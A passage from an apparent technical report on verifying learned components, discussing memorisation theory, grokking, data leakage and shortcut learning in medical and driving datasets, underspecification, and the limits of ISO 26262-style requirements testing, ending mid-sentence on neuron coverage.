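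Suppose a learner can't label a subpopulation correctly without at least one example of it, and its training set of n examples contains exactly one. The learner can either store that example's label or get the subpopulation wrong. Storing the label improves accuracy by about 1/n if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, and by almost nothing if the subpopulation is much rarer. The learner can't distinguish these two situations from a single example, so it has to store the label in both to get the benefit of the useful ones.

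Feldman turned this argument into a theorem:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set, so τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹], where α is a subpopulation's frequency. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. Failing to store these examples raises a learner's error on new cases by up to 8 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47). With ten equally common classes, lucky guesses reduce this to about 7 points, on top of a lowest achievable error of about 15%. If there were only 100 equally common subpopulations, each would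 have about 500 examples and the argument would not apply.

The same reasoning explains why learners memorise some wrong labels. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) notes that a mislabelled example looks statistically the same during training as a useful example of a rare subpopulation. A learner that stores the useful examples will therefore store the mislabelled ones too. But if the subpopulation has many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and storing the wrong one can do harm.

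The theorem depends on the assumption that examples from one subpopulation are of little use for learning about another. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* says it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### Testing the long-tail theory

Feldman and Zhang checked whether real networks behave as the theory predicts. They had calculated memorisation scores using networks that each trained on only part of the data, and they reused these networks to measure the *influence* of each training image on each test image. Influence is how much more often networks label the test image correctly when the training image was included in their training data. They then looked for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test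 image.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 888 (8.9% of the test set) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test images that depended strongly on only one training image | 774 | 1,298 |

They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall drop. Storing those training images had therefore helped with a few similar test images and made almost no difference elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

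Part of the benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. When an influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in different photographs. The overall benefit of memorised images was also modest, since removing the most memorised 32% of ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random.

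The number of test images that depended on a single training image is the important result for safety. Rare situations on the road are often the dangerous ones, such as a person lying in the carriageway or a lorry on its side, and a detector's behaviour in them may depend on one or two photographs. If somebody labelled the only photograph wrongly, the training data has no other example to correct the mistake.

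An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal this. If a situation makes up one case in 50,000, a test set of 10,000 images has only about an 18% chance of including it. Feldman and Zhang expect techniques that limit memorisation, including model compression, to reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups. A developer who compresses a detector to fit a car's computer might therefore lose accuracy on rare cases first, while average accuracy barely changes.

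### Grokking

Sometimes a network memorises first and learns the general rule only much later, which is called *grokking*. In between, it fits its training set perfectly but does badly on new cases. The standard example is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 7 gives 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. For a prime number p there are p(p − 1) such divisions. Song and Ye trained small transformers on half of these divisions (6,328 when p = 113) and tested them on the other half. When a network groks, training accuracy reaches 99% and stays there while test accuracy catches up, so the change can't be detected from training accuracy alone.

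Researchers have proposed several explanations for the late switch. One is that *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, may gradually favour the general rule because the network needs smaller parameters to express the rule than to store a table.

Song and Ye asked why some networks grok and others learn the rule straight away. They compared how long a network takes to memorise with how long it takes to generalise. They estimated the first by training the network on the same number of random labels, and the second by timing how long it took to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen divisions. Very small networks learned neither the training set nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones learned the rule before they had time to memorise. Even larger ones memorised first and grokked later.

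The order changes because memorisation speeds up more than generalisation does as networks grow. Song and Ye found that the time needed to memorise depends mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill, and is roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data. If the data would fill half the capacity, memorising takes about 3,100 passes. In a network five times larger, it takes about 37. The network size at which memorising and generalising take equally long correlates with the size at which grokking begins, although the prediction is consistently somewhat off.

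The fitted curves also implied that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would grok consistently. Song and Ye tested several sizes at 197 and 199, and none showed a delay in all ten of its runs. This result supports the theory because it lies outside the fitted range. However, the evidence comes from small networks on a single kind of problem, and some memorisation may have occurred during the time Song and Ye attributed to generalisation.

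### Theories in which rules and facts coexist

Some tasks require both a rule and stored exceptions. English speakers form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but have to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) models such a task mathematically. Each input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of w·x, where w is a hidden set of weights that defines the rule. Otherwise, a coin toss sets the label, which then represents a fact. The training data doesn't mark which labels are facts. The learner's *generalisation error* is the share of new inputs on which it breaks the rule, and its *memorisation error* is the share of facts that it recalls wrongly.

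The training data in this model are identical to data with random labelling errors. If ε is 10%, about 5% of the labels contradict the rule, because half the coin tosses agree with it by chance. The data don't show whether those labels are valuable exceptions or mistakes. That depends on what the user wants the model to do, which is why an algorithm can't simply remove the "bad" labels from a pedestrian dataset.

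Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs and behave like extremely wide networks with a fixed first layer. With enough spare capacity, all the non-linear kernels they considered could recall every fact, but the amount of regularisation that gave the best generalisation often made recall worse. Only certain kernels achieved the best possible generalisation and perfect recall together. In experiments on CIFAR-10 images, features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced this conflict, which may be one reason deep networks do both so well.

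The balance between memorising and generalising also depends on the amount of training data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Models trained on few images mostly reproduced them, while models trained on many mostly generated new ones. Larger models needed more data to make this switch. At intermediate amounts of data, some outputs were *spurious*, meaning that they didn't match any training image but the model produced nearly the same image repeatedly. A check that only compares outputs with the training data would count these as new.

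Fitting the training set doesn't guarantee generalisation, even with plenty of data. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied networks that memorise N examples with as few parameters as possible, roughly √N. They proved that for almost any data distribution, some such network fits all the examples but generalises badly. They also proved that for any fixed width, there are data with more dimensions than that width on which no memorising network of that width generalises. These results concern which networks exist, and gradient descent may rarely find the bad ones.

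### Does memorisation help or harm?

Some of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Memorization in deep learning* that many papers use "memorization" as a synonym for "learning" or "fitting". But there is also a real dispute about whether networks need to memorise.

Arpit and colleagues found that some kinds of regularisation, especially *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, made it much harder for networks to fit random labels but did not reduce their accuracy on real data. Feldman argues that this does not show memorisation is unnecessary. On the real data, almost all of the regularised networks still fitted their training sets nearly perfectly while scoring at most 78% on the test, so they must have memorised many labels. Only two of the techniques kept training accuracy down to about 97%, and with those two, test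 accuracy fell as networks became less able to fit random labels.

Feldman also cites results from *differential privacy*, a training method that strictly limits the effect of any single example. It reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on a dataset of house numbers, but only from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, where the images vary much less. These results fit the long-tail theory, but they aren't a clean test of it, because some of the loss may come from the random noise that such methods add.

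*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them. If that holds for driving, a network that has memorised one photograph of a person in a costume and another of a person in dense fog might cope better with a costumed person in fog.

There is also good evidence that memorisation can do harm. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet without regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.2% and then fell to 59.8% as training continued, though they saw no such drop on CIFAR-10. Storing wrong labels also directly causes the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues measured. Memorisation is most likely to help when labels are mostly right and many subpopulations have only one or two examples, and most likely to harm when wrong labels are common in subpopulations with many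 examples.

A large driving dataset probably contains both mislabelled examples and rare, correctly labelled ones. Early stopping might keep a network from memorising hundreds of mislabelled cars, but also from memorising its only photograph of an overturned lorry. Average accuracy could then rise while the detector got worse at recognising overturned lorries, so a developer who limits memorisation needs to measure accuracy on rare groups separately.

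## Why can a model pass a held-out test for the wrong reasons?

A held-out score is an average, so a model can fail completely on a rare group without the score changing much. Koopman and Wagner give the example of pedestrians in wheelchairs. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and a detector's score is the share of all pedestrians it finds. The detector can miss every wheelchair user and still score up to 99.9%. The more dangerous of two detectors can even score higher. A detector that finds 99.5% of the other pedestrians but no wheelchair users scores 99.4%, while one that finds 99.3% of both groups scores 99.3%. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would include about ten wheelchair users, and unless somebody had labelled them, missing all ten would look the same as any other ten errors.

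Averaging can hide a model's failure on part of a test. A model that has not learned the task can also do well on the rest, and one common reason is that the test cases are not really new.

### Leakage

*Leakage* between training and test data means that the test set contains copies of training cases, or cases closely related to them. It usually happens by accident. A hospital scanner produces a stack of images of one head, and a car's camera records many frames of one street. If a developer shuffles all the images and sets aside a fifth for testing, nearly every test image will have a closely related image in the training set. If a patient has 13 images and one is in the test set, the chance that the other 12 are all there too is about 0.2¹², or 4 in a billion. A network can then recognise the patient and repeat the diagnosis it memorised from another image.

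Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much this matters. They cut three-dimensional brain scans of patients and healthy people into flat slices and trained three networks to tell the two groups apart. They divided the slices between training and test sets in two ways, either at random or with all of each person's slices in the same set. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the three networks.

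| Data | Split by slice | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | 99% | 54–57% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| 200 people with random labels | 94–96% | 49–53% |

For the last row, the researchers gave each person a random diagnosis, so nothing in the scans could predict a new person's diagnosis. The networks still scored about 95% when the training set included other slices from the same people as the test slices. They could only have done this by recognising those people. Leakage also made the smaller Alzheimer's dataset look at least as good as the larger one, although the networks learned less from it.

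Published results had the same problem. Hon and Khan reported 96.25% accuracy on the 200-person Alzheimer's dataset. Yagis and colleagues trained similar networks and got about 97% when they split the data by slice, but 66% when they split it by person. Their networks overfitted heavily, though, so better training might have raised the 66% and narrowed the gap.

The gap can be much smaller. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They compared a split that let the same patient appear in both the training and test sets with one that didn't, matching the two for size and for the number of each tumour type. Keeping patients apart lowered accuracy by only 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points, probably because a tumour is often visible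 in a single slice, so the networks could learn from the tumour itself. Even so, one network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 93.9%, which means its error rate more than tripled, from 1.8% to 6.1%.

A search for duplicate images in this study found none, so removing exact copies would not have reduced the leakage. Leakage also made the networks' confidence scores look more reliable. The average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points with the split by image and 3.2 with the split by patient. An engineer who used the network's confidence to decide when to hand over to a human would have trusted it too much. Li and Oluwadare could not establish that the networks recognised individual patients, since slices from one patient also share anatomy and scanner settings. Either way, the split by patient is the relevant test, because a new patient brings new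 anatomy.

Public datasets can carry leakage from one project to the next. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images in a popular brain-tumour collection back to the original hospital data. Of those 201, 192 had another slice from the same patient in the training set.

Removing relatives of the test examples from the training set also shrinks it, which could lower accuracy by itself. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether this explained the drop in accuracy for networks that classify malicious software from pictures of its code. The experimenters fixed a test set, removed every relative of its images from the remaining data, and then trained on either one image per group of near-duplicates or a random selection that included duplicates. Adding the duplicates didn't restore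 accuracy to the original score, so the drop came from the test images that had copies in the original training set. In the smallest dataset, however, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

A driving model can pass a held-out test because the test covers places that were in its training data. In online mapping, a network uses a car's cameras and laser scanners to draw a map of the road around it. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, were within 5 metres of a training sample, as were 40% of those in another dataset, Argoverse 2. A network can do well on such a test by recognising the place and recalling the map it stored. When the researchers took the training and test data from different areas, some methods lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and some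 earlier conclusions about which designs work best changed.

### Shortcuts

A test set can be free of leakage and still have the same data-collection quirks as the training data. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in the conditions of use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. According to the labels, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

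The researchers trained a network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on X-rays from new patients at those hospitals and from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test set from its two training hospitals and 0.815 at Indiana. But it scored lower on each training hospital separately than on the two pooled, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

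A model can score well on a held-out test that pools X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH by identifying which hospital each X-ray came from. Mount Sinai supplied about 91.5% of the pneumonia cases, and NIH about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Suppose a program ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs. If we pair a random pneumonia case with a random X-ray without pneumonia, therst is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH 73% of the time (0.915 × 0.80), and the program orders these pairs correctly. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as half right. The total is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program of this kind.

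The hospital was also easy to recognise. A second network identified the source of 22,050 out of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 out of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. But in a sample of NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

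To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, the researchers built artificial training sets of 20,000 patients. In every set, half the patients came from each hospital and 5% overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
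|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest internal score had the highest external score. A developer who chose among these five by held-out score would have picked the network that did worst at Indiana.

The external figures are imprecise because Indiana's data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Mount Sinai's labels also counted possible pneumonia more readily than the others did. Pooling the original data may still have been worthwhile, since networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 at Indiana. The experiment with artificial training sets is therefore stronger evidence that networks use the hospital as a cue, while the original comparison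 shows how far an internal score can overstate performance elsewhere.

The same problem can occur in data from a single hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates. A network identified which of the two departments each X-ray came from without error. The researchers noticed the differences in the images only when they looked through them by hand.

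A simpler example comes from aviation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company. The project studied a system that uses a camera to find other aircraft. In one demonstration, a network meant to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a tall pylon. The pylon resembles the triangular shape of a cone, as Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* also describes.

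If the collected images contain no cones, a triangle of that shape is good evidence of a helicopter. The held-out images come from the same collection, so they support the same wrong conclusion. This is one illustrated error, not a measured failure rate. To correct this kind of error, the developers would need photographs of cones rather than more photographs of helicopters.

### A shortcut with memorised exceptions

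In the pneumonia study, identifying the hospital gave the network information it couldn't get from the lungs alone, which raised its score. But networks also use shortcuts when the true feature would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed why this happens even in tasks that are easy to learn. It can happen even when the training data contains exceptions that should correct the model. If a few cows stand on sand, for example, a model that identifies cows by the grass will get those photographs wrong, and training should push it towards using the animal instead.

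*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) explains how memorisation can remove that pressure. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. In 900 of them, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. In the other 100, the backgrounds are reversed. The background is easier to learn than the animal's shape, so the model learns it first and gets the 900 right.

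The rule the model learns next depends on whether it can tell individual photographs apart. If it can't, it has to use the animal to fit the 100 exceptions, and so learns the right rule. If each photograph has its own incidental details, such as a particular pattern of pebbles, the model can instead memorise the exceptions by those details. Its training loss then approaches zero while it still relies on the background for every other photograph.

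The usual loss for classification is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right label. Each example pushes on the model's output in proportion to 1 − p, so an exception with p = 0.1 pushes with a strength of 0.9. Once the model has memorised it and p has risen to 0.999, the push is only 0.001. The 100 photographs that contradicted the shortcut are still in the training set, but they now have almost no effect on what the model learns.

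Bayat and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models. As the training set grows and weight decay shrinks towards zero, the model fits every training example, with or without incidental details. Without them, the probability that it labels a new example correctly approaches 1. With enough of them, and a shortcut strong enough to be learned first, the probability that its answer on a new example matches the background approaches 1. Such a model would score about 90% on held-out photographs from the same collection and 50% on photographs where animals and backgrounds are unrelated. The ten-point drop from training to test would probably not alarm anyone, because many useful networks have a larger drop.

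They also tested real networks on standard datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for some groups. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The researchers compared ordinary training with their own method, memorisation-aware training. This method first trains two networks, each on half the data, and uses each to predict the labels of the other half. It then trains a final network with a higher loss on the examples where those predictions were wrong. In the table, "worst group" is the model's lowest accuracy on any one group.

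| Dataset | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Memorisation-aware, average | Memorisation-aware, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 97.3% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 95.6% | 47.2% | 92.4% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 82.4% | 67.9% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 83.1% | 69.5% | 84.3% | 74.0% |

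On three of the four datasets, the model with the higher average accuracy did worse on its worst group. On CelebA, a model with an average accuracy of nearly 96% was wrong more than half the time on one group.

There is some direct evidence that memorisation plays a part. Using a faster approximation to Feldman's measure, Bayat and colleagues found that ordinary training produced higher memorisation scores for birds on unusual backgrounds than for birds on typical ones. Memorisation-aware training lowered the scores and made them more even. But the improvement in accuracy doesn't by itself prove the explanation, because another method, which simply gives more weight to badly predicted examples, reached 90.4% on the worst Waterbirds group. The theorem also covers only linear models.

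This mechanism is compatible with Feldman's argument that storing rare cases can raise accuracy. Storing a photograph of a cow on sand differs from storing the only photograph of an overturned lorry, because the cow photograph is also evidence against a wrong rule that the model applies to thousands of other cases.

### Underspecification

Sometimes a good rule and a bad one fit the data equally well, so neither gets a better training or test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that have similar held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere.

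A simple epidemic model shows how a model can pass a held-out test and still be wrong about what happens later. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. This rate is 0.1 if β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.6 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data and predict the next few days equally well. But by the standard formula for this model, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% in the first version and 1.5% in the second. If a forecaster fits the model by gradient descent, the version they get depends on the starting values.

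D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting parameters and other chance events in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artificially damaged versions of them, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

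| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the standard deviation of their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs were normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 copies would differ by about 11 percentage points. Scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do better on damaged images. The larger network was much more accurate on damaged images, but its copies varied more than twice as much as the smaller network's on images with altered contrast.

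The same thing happened with medical networks that the researchers describe as designed for real-world use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images didn't explain this. Two copies had almost equally accurate confidence on the four familiar cameras, but the accuracy of their confidence differed markedly on the fifth. Among ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy also varied more on some skin types than overall, although the evidence for this was weaker.

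Unlike the shortcut in the pneumonia study, this problem varies between copies of the model. In that study, using the hospital as a cue raised the internal score, so retraining would probably have produced another network that used it. When a procedure is underspecified, a better model with the same score may exist, but the developer can't use that score to identify it. If a developer later retrains a pedestrian detector with a new seed and gets the same held-out accuracy, the old results for rain or glare may not apply to the new network.

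*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to comparisons in medical imaging. Its simulations suggest that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another. Suppose each model's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two models, each trained once, then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, points. A researcher needs a difference of about 2.8 points to conclude at the usual 95% level that one training method is better. Training each model several times reduces this figure, but using a larger test set doesn't.

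### What better tests catch and miss

Researchers found most of the failures above by testing, so the fault arguably lies in poor tests rather than in testing itself. Splitting data by patient or by area exposes most leakage, and testing on X-rays from Indiana exposed the inflated pneumonia score. Testing on later data can also help. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two datasets from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The two periods overlap, so the passage of time may be only part of the reason for the drop.

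But external data can share the original flaw. Many NIH X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube. Other hospitals use chest tubes too, so the network could pass an external test and then miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Separate sources may also contain the same people. *bioLeak* (2026) found nearly identical samples in different public studies of gene activity, probably from the same patients. Holding out a whole study therefore doesn't guarantee that the test data are independent.

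Reporting results by subgroup would reveal the missed wheelchair users if somebody has labelled them and the test set contains enough of them. Getting enough is often hard. D'Amour and colleagues' skin-condition test set had 109 images of one skin type, which they considered too few for a reliable conclusion about how much the copies varied.

In a *counterfactual test*, the tester changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. A tester could paste a cow onto sand, or a wheelchair user into an ordinary street scene. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared this approach with real changes in chest X-ray data. Altered images correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in every comparison between types of scanner, and in 83% of comparisons for differences in patients' recorded sex.

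Developers can also check a model's decisions for shortcuts. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Cima and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled a husky as a wolf. A saliency map showed that it was responding to the snow in the background. They recommend such methods as an extra check on whether the data match the intended conditions of use. But they warn that the maps can give false confidence, since earlier research found that some popular kinds hardly depend on what the model has learned. A map that highlights the animal is also weak reassurance, because it shows which part of the image affected the output but not which features the network used there.

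All of these checks depend on somebody choosing the right groups, sites or changes to examine. In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky argue that people have to justify the assumption that future conditions will be similar enough to past ones, because a test score can't. A tester could have checked the aircraft detector's response to traffic cones with a handful of photographs, but only if they had thought to test cones.

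## Why does requirements-based verification break down for learned components?

In conventional engineering, written requirements list the cases to test, so testers don't have to think of traffic cones themselves. In 2016, Koopman and Wagner argued that testers have no such document for a component trained on examples, and that the obvious substitutes have problems too.

### Koopman and Wagner's argument

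In the V model, each test on the right arm checks something that engineers wrote down on the left arm. The makers of a pedestrian detector write code that trains and runs a network, but the same code could detect traffic signs. The labelled photographs make it a pedestrian detector. The training set is therefore in effect the requirements, and the rules that the network learns from it are the design.

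It is hard to tell whether requirements in this form are complete. The braking requirement of v²/14 + 5 metres covers every speed up to 40 m/s, while a photograph directly covers only the scene it shows. If the training set lacks a moderately rare case, the network may not behave as its makers expect. They could write requirements for collecting the data, such as a minimum number of pedestrians at night, in rain or in wheelchairs, but somebody would then have to show that the list of conditions is complete. If the list omits traffic cones, for example, a dataset can meet every requirement and still contain none.

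Validation data might expose what the list missed, but Koopman and Wagner argue that overfitting goes undetected unless these data are independent of the training data in every respect except the features the network is supposed to use. For instance, if one camera took all the photographs, a network that relies on a quirk of that camera's lens will pass validation. Nobody can list every accidental feature in advance, so a team can't easily show that its data meet this condition.

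When testing finds a fault in hand-written code, a programmer edits a few lines and works out what else the edit affects. To fix a fault in a learned detector, developers add photographs and retrain it, which can change any of its parameters. Even a small change to the data might produce different rules, including for cases that the old network handled correctly. The earlier test results apply only to the old network, so developers need to revalidate the detector after each fix.

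Engineers could work around much of this if they could read the learned rules. They could look for accidental features directly, or compare the rules before and after retraining. But the rules are weighted combinations of features that people usually can't interpret, which Koopman and Wagner call a lack of "legibility".

This argument is about what can go wrong and doesn't establish how often each problem occurs. Calling the training set "requirements" is also a little loose, because a component has to satisfy its requirements, while a detector shouldn't reproduce a wrong label.

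### What counts as a pedestrian?

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that the left arm of the V model depends on the assumption that engineers fully specify a component's behaviour, so that they can verify each level of detail against the one above. A learned component can meet this assumption at some levels. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract but complete, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting somebody. They can also write detailed requirements for the data and check the data against them. But they have no rule between these two levels that determines, for any given image, whether the detector should report a pedestrian.

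Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves open whether to count somebody sitting on the kerb, a child on a scooter or a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Engineers could settle these cases one by one, but they would still need to define "person" in terms of the millions of pixel values the detector receives.

Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that functions of this kind may be "inherently unspecifiable". Psychological research indicates that rules only partly define human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also rely on examples. If so, more careful documentation won't produce a complete specification, and the lack of one is why engineers use machine learning. Even if a network had memorised nothing, engineers would still have no complete specification to verify it against.

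Training cannot replace verification either. It fits a network to its training set as closely as the model and the training procedure allow. A close fit is therefore not independent evidence that the network is correct, and Zhang and colleagues' networks also fit random labels.

### Tracing and reviewing a network

An auditor can trace the braking function's requirement to the line of code that compares the gap with the threshold. They can trace "detect pedestrians at night" to a set of night photographs and a test on other night photographs, but not to any particular part of the network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, say this is because people can't interpret the network's weights.

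Tracing code back to requirements normally reveals functions that nobody asked for, such as a block of code left over from an older product. The aircraft detector that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter also had an unwanted function. But the weights responsible were probably the same ones that recognised real helicopters, so there was no separate block to find.

The problem gets worse if a team trains one network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. A conventional design has separate units for finding the lane and planning a path, and engineers can test each one. Researchers may identify parts of the trained network that do similar jobs, but Salay and colleagues warn that those parts can change arbitrarily if the team retrains the network on slightly different data. They recommend that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside individual components.

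They also checked which of the standard's software techniques still work. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists 75, of which 34 apply to single units. Some of these carry over unchanged, such as testing values at the edge of a range, or deliberately breaking connections to see how the component responds. Others need adapting, such as a walk-through, in which colleagues review the code together. About 40% don't apply at all, including a rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

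These figures don't mean that 60% of the assurance survives, because many of the highly recommended techniques that carry over are for the lower integrity levels, where failures matter less. A technique's purpose can also still apply when its wording doesn't. The rule on variable names exists to make code clear enough for people to spot errors, so Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should state that purpose and let developers meet it in other ways. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), goes through Part 6 requirement by requirement, adapts each one and proposes new ones to fill the gaps.

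Aviation engineers reached a similar conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint statement of concerns by SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE, considers whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning. According to a summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues, existing standards do not provide for specifications that consist of data, gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, and conventional methods are less likely to predict or detect that behaviour. The statement concludes that conventional methods are not sufficient on their own. They still apply to the computer that runs the network and the ordinary code around it.

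### Structural coverage

*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's code that its tests run. It helps testers find behaviour that the requirements don't mention. Suppose a programmer gives the braking function a special case for speeds above 30 m/s and forgets to document it. The tests at 20 m/s never run those lines, so coverage stays below 100% and somebody investigates.

A neural network has few such branches. It puts every input through the same multiplications and additions, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. The storing learner in the braking example also runs the same search through its stored pairs at every speed, so a test at 12 m/s gives full coverage without revealing the failure at 35 m/s.

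*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage* as a replacement. A neuron is one unit of the network, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

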